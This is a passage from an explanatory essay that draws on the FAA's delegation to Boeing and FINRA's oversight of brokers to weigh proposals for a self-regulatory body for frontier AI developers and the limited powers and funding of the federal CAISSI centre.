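- **November 2016:** The FAA had by now delegated 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, compared with 28 of 87 at the start.
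- **December 2018:** After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came three months later.

Different people at the FAA knew some of the facts, but they did not put them together. The international panel thought the FAA had been too little involved, and knew too little about what MCAS did, to judge whether Boeing's tests were adequate. It did not consider heavy delegation unsafe in itself. But an agency with 40 people overseeing 1,500 depends on the company to tell it which few systems need a closer look, and Boeing had a reason not to.

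In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the engineers who represented the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The House committee also described cases in which the FAA's own managers sided with Boeing against the agency's technical specialists, for instance over how well the MAX's rudder cables would survive an engine breaking apart.

Boeing's competitors had no reason to put pressure on it. A nuclear accident would have threatened every operator, but Airbus sold more planes than Boeing after the crashes. The grounding of the MAX cost Boeing around $20 billion, and in 2021 the company agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of about $244 million, to settle a charge of conspiring to deceive the FAA. Even costs this large do little to deter managers who don't believe that an accident will happen.

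Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020:

- The FAA has to approve the individual engineers whom a large manufacturer picks to act for it.
- Manufacturers have to disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the plane's controls without a command from the pilot.
- Before delegating decisions about a critical or unusual design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react.
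- Managers may not interfere with the engineers who act for the FAA, and those engineers may speak to the agency directly.
- The FAA can spend more on hiring its own specialists.

The Act deals fairly directly with what went wrong over MCAS, but it is less clear that it changed Boeing. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in February 2024 that employees still doubted they could raise safety concerns without retaliation. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out the bolts that should have held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's factory and also found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

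### FINRA and the stockbrokers

American stockbrokers can't choose a more lenient regulator. Any firm that trades securities for customers must belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a budget of $1.3 billion, funded by industry fees. That budget is almost as large as that of its federal supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

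FINRA writes the rules, subject to the SEC's approval. A major change goes out for public comment first and often takes a few months. A minor one takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC requires most of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

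The SEC imposed some of these conditions after a scandal. Dealers on the Nasdaq market could quote prices in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used public data to show that dealers almost never quoted odd eighths, such as 1/8 or 3/8, for 70 of the 100 heavily traded shares they examined. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. The SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police its own dealers and required changes to the predecessor's board.

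Both FINRA and the SEC failed to catch Bernard Madoff's fraud. Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA, and he had helped lead FINRA's predecessor. When his scheme collapsed in December 2008, customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which did not exist. FINRA argued that the fraud was in his investment-advice business, which was the SEC's responsibility, but a committee of FINRA's own board found that FINRA's examiners had missed opportunities to investigate.

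The SEC had no such excuse. Its inspector general found that it had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had examined or investigated him five times, but never checked with a third party that his trades had happened. In 2006 Madoff gave investigators the number of his account at the central clearing house and assumed they were about to catch him, but they didn't check the account. Many of the staff on these cases had little experience of trading and accepted explanations that a specialist would have doubted.

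FINRA's committee found a worse lapse in the case of Allen Stanford, who sold fraudulent certificates of deposit from a bank in Antigua. Between 2003 and 2005, at least five sources gave FINRA's predecessor credible warnings. Its staff hesitated partly because they were unsure whether the certificates were securities. This kind of uncertainty can lead each regulator to assume that another is responsible.

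Brokers share some of the cost of one another's frauds. After Madoff's fraud, contributions to the fund that protects customers of failed brokers rose from a flat $150 a year to 0.25% of a firm's net revenue. But a broker with thousands of competitors has little influence over any of them, and customers can move to an honest broker, so brokers put much less pressure on each other than nuclear operators do.

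Ordinary misconduct is easier to see, because FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru (2019) used these records to show that about 7% of financial advisers had a history of misconduct, and that 44% of those who lost their jobs over it found another in the industry within a year. These findings reflect poorly on FINRA's discipline, but outsiders couldn't do a similar study of INPO because its scores are secret. Since 2010, Congress has also required the Government Accountability Office to review every three years how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

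### A self-regulatory body for AI

Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, wants Congress to adapt FINRA's model for frontier AI. His proposal builds on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group through which developers already share some work on managing risks. All the major American developers except xAI belong to it.

1. Congress creates a new supervising agency and requires developers above certain thresholds, such as computing power, revenue or research spending, to join the Forum.
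2. Each member gets a seat on the Forum's board alongside independent directors, whom the agency has to approve. Members' fees pay for the staff, so salaries do not have to follow government scales.
3. The Forum writes safety rules. Major ones need public comment and the agency's approval, within months. Small updates, such as a new version of a test, take effect at once unless the agency suspends them.
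4. The Forum can fine a developer that breaks the rules, suspend its model or, in extreme cases, bar it from operating. The agency could also go to court itself if the Forum failed to act.

If a new model scored above a set level on a test of biological risk, the developer would have to run further tests and give the Forum the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to add safeguards or hold the model back.

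Thomas's main argument is that if every developer had to meet the same standard, none would lose customers by meeting it. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because rivals had made no such promise. A mandatory standard is better than a voluntary scheme at dealing with the version of the mutual deferral game in which a check works only if everyone contributes.

Thomas also thinks his design is more efficient than a regulatory market. Under Hadfield and Clark's proposal, he argues, the government would need its own tests to confirm that private regulators were doing their job, so two groups of specialists would repeat the same work, while a single body could do the audits itself. But the history of the three industries suggests that this second layer of checks is not wasted. The NRC had to step in at Peach Bottom, and the FAA could not judge Boeing's tests because it had not looked closely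 enough at what MCAS did. For its approval to mean anything, Thomas's agency would need nearly as much expertise as Hadfield and Clark's government.

With perhaps a dozen members, each of them powerful, the industry body could be captured by the companies it oversees. If every member has a board seat, independent directors would need at least 13 seats to outvote them. Thomas suggests strong independent representation, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He notes that developers already lobby in private and would rather bring their influence into a public process. He also argues that Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers, whereas officials could watch a dozen developers closely. That seems too hopeful, because Madoff came to the SEC's attention repeatedly and investigators failed to check his story. The FAA's oversight of Boeing also failed, even though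 it had only one company to watch.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggests a stricter safeguard, which is to fund the work of defining "safe" entirely from outside the industry. Developers could still fund shared testing equipment, but they would not pay the people who set their limits. The body would still depend on developers for information and probably for recruits.

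**Antitrust.** Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking the law against cartels. A statute would protect the Forum's members when they followed approved rules, as a statute already does for FINRA's members. Agreements among competitors warrant suspicion because, as the Nasdaq dealers showed, an industry body can shelter one that benefits its members and harms their customers. A minimum testing period might make models safer and also temporarily shield the leading companies from competition. The agency would have to judge whether it was approving a safety measure or a limit on competition, and public comment from smaller rivals and customers should help.

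**Newcomers and non-members.** Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, warns against a system that benefits a few established companies at the public's expense. Thomas replies that a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to train, so compliance costs would hardly keep anyone out. That is a fair point about cost, but members of an industry body could also write rules that suit their own methods. For example, they could require safeguards that only a company hosting its own model can provide, so a developer that gives its model away for download could not comply.

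Foreign developers are harder to regulate. FINRA's power to exclude a broker matters because the broker needs access to American markets, but anyone can copy a Chinese model once it is on the internet. The law could forbid American companies to use the model, but this would do little to stop criminals or foreign spies.

Courts could also limit the Forum's power to act quickly. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a broker before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution restricts how much government power a private body can exercise. For this reason, Thomas would give the agency the final say. But if an order to suspend a dangerous model had to wait for officials to review it, they would need to understand the danger within hours.

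### From federal oversight to an industry plan

The idea gained powerful supporters in the summer of 2026. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Later, they would have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, most of the board would be independent, start-ups would be exempt, and the rules would cover models from any country. Hassabis did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers take part.

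Sam Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the plan. Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the FAA, with legal power to block unsafe models. The Boeing case suggests that such an agency would also need enough engineers to know when to use that power. The case is not an argument against granting the power, since the FAA had it all along.

The White House was considering a similar arrangement. Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a plan for an AI regulator under the SEC. Developers wanted more predictable treatment. In June, export controls had led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI had changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the government had overreacted.

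By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and had originally wanted federal oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

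This plan resembles FINRA more in name than in design. FINRA membership is compulsory, and the SEC can reject its rules. A voluntary body with no agency above it is closer to the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, whose members cut their pollution more slowly than other firms. It might do better than Responsible Care because it would have few members, all of whom fear a disaster that brings harsh regulation. But each member would gain customers if a rival had to withdraw a model, so their position is somewhere between that of the nuclear operators and that of Boeing and Airbus. Without a statute, they would also have less protection if someone challenged their agreements as anticompetitive.

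### Whether the US government could supervise such a body

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small centre in the Commerce Department, is the nearest thing the federal government has to a technical supervisor for AI. Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| Supervisor | Must companies give it access? | Can it stop them? | What can the public see? |
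|---|---|---|---|
| **NRC** | Yes, and it has inspectors at every plant | Yes, it can shut a reactor | Its own inspection reports, but not INPO's |
| **FAA** | Yes, though it relied on Boeing to point out what mattered | Yes, it can ground an aircraft | Little until an accident investigation |
| **SEC** | Yes | Yes, it can suspend or bar a broker | FINRA's proposed rules and brokers' disciplinary records |
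| **CAISSI** | No, it has voluntary agreements | No | No new assessments of models since June 2026 |

CAISI has better access to models than its legal position suggests. NIST's May announcement of the centre's newest agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, reports that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Axios reported that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue in revised form. CAISI's testers may therefore see more of a new model than the FAA's engineers saw of MCAS. But a company could end its agreement, perhaps just when it has something to hide.

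CAISI has a skilled but small staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and says the head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. CAISI receives $10 million a year from Congress, or about $15 million for 2026 if part of a loan is counted. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times that 2026 total and more than three times the staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation for several models in 2026 listed multiple weaknesses that the British institute had found and none that CAISI had found.

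The think tank IFP estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that price, the money from Congress would pay for fewer than 30 people, with nothing left for computing. The FAA had about 40 people overseeing Boeing alone, which was too few. The EU's AI Office has 40 people working on AI safety.

IFP estimates that a basic version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. The larger figure covers testing models and developing standards but not supervising an industry body, so a supervisor would probably cost more. Pay is also a difficulty, because IFP assumes a salary of about $195,000, close to the top of the ordinary federal scale, and says that senior researchers would need more than the scale allows.

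More staff would not help if decision-makers could ignore them. CAISSI had apparently tested the model days before the government restricted Mythos and Fable, but Transformer reports that its findings had little influence. The president's advisers and cabinet members argued over the decision instead. This differs from the Madoff case, in which the SEC's staff had legal powers but lacked the knowledge to use them. CAISSI had no powers, and the officials who did made little use of what it knew.

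CAISSI's independence has also weakened. The White House removed one director after four days in April, and his successor resigned within months. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that officials had asked CAISSI staff to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had earlier reported that three senior officials would move there. Supporters hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre more money and more influence, which it lacked over Mythos. They may be right. But evaluators who work for the White House will find it harder to deliver a result that the president does not want, and the public can no longer compare their findings with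 the government's decisions.

The centre's purpose is mixed as well. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both testing for dangerous capabilities and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among the centre's tasks. Congress has separated such jobs before. It split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because the same body was promoting nuclear power and regulating it, and in 1996 it removed the FAA's duty to promote aviation. Separating the jobs is an easy first step, but Boeing's influence over the FAA more than a decade later suggests that it is not enough.

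A bill from some members of Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISSI's role into law, which would make the centre harder for an administration to abolish. It would also authorise up to $20 million for the centre and order a study of whether it needs more powers or should move elsewhere in government. The $20 million is less than IFP's basic version would cost, and developers could still refuse the centre's tests.
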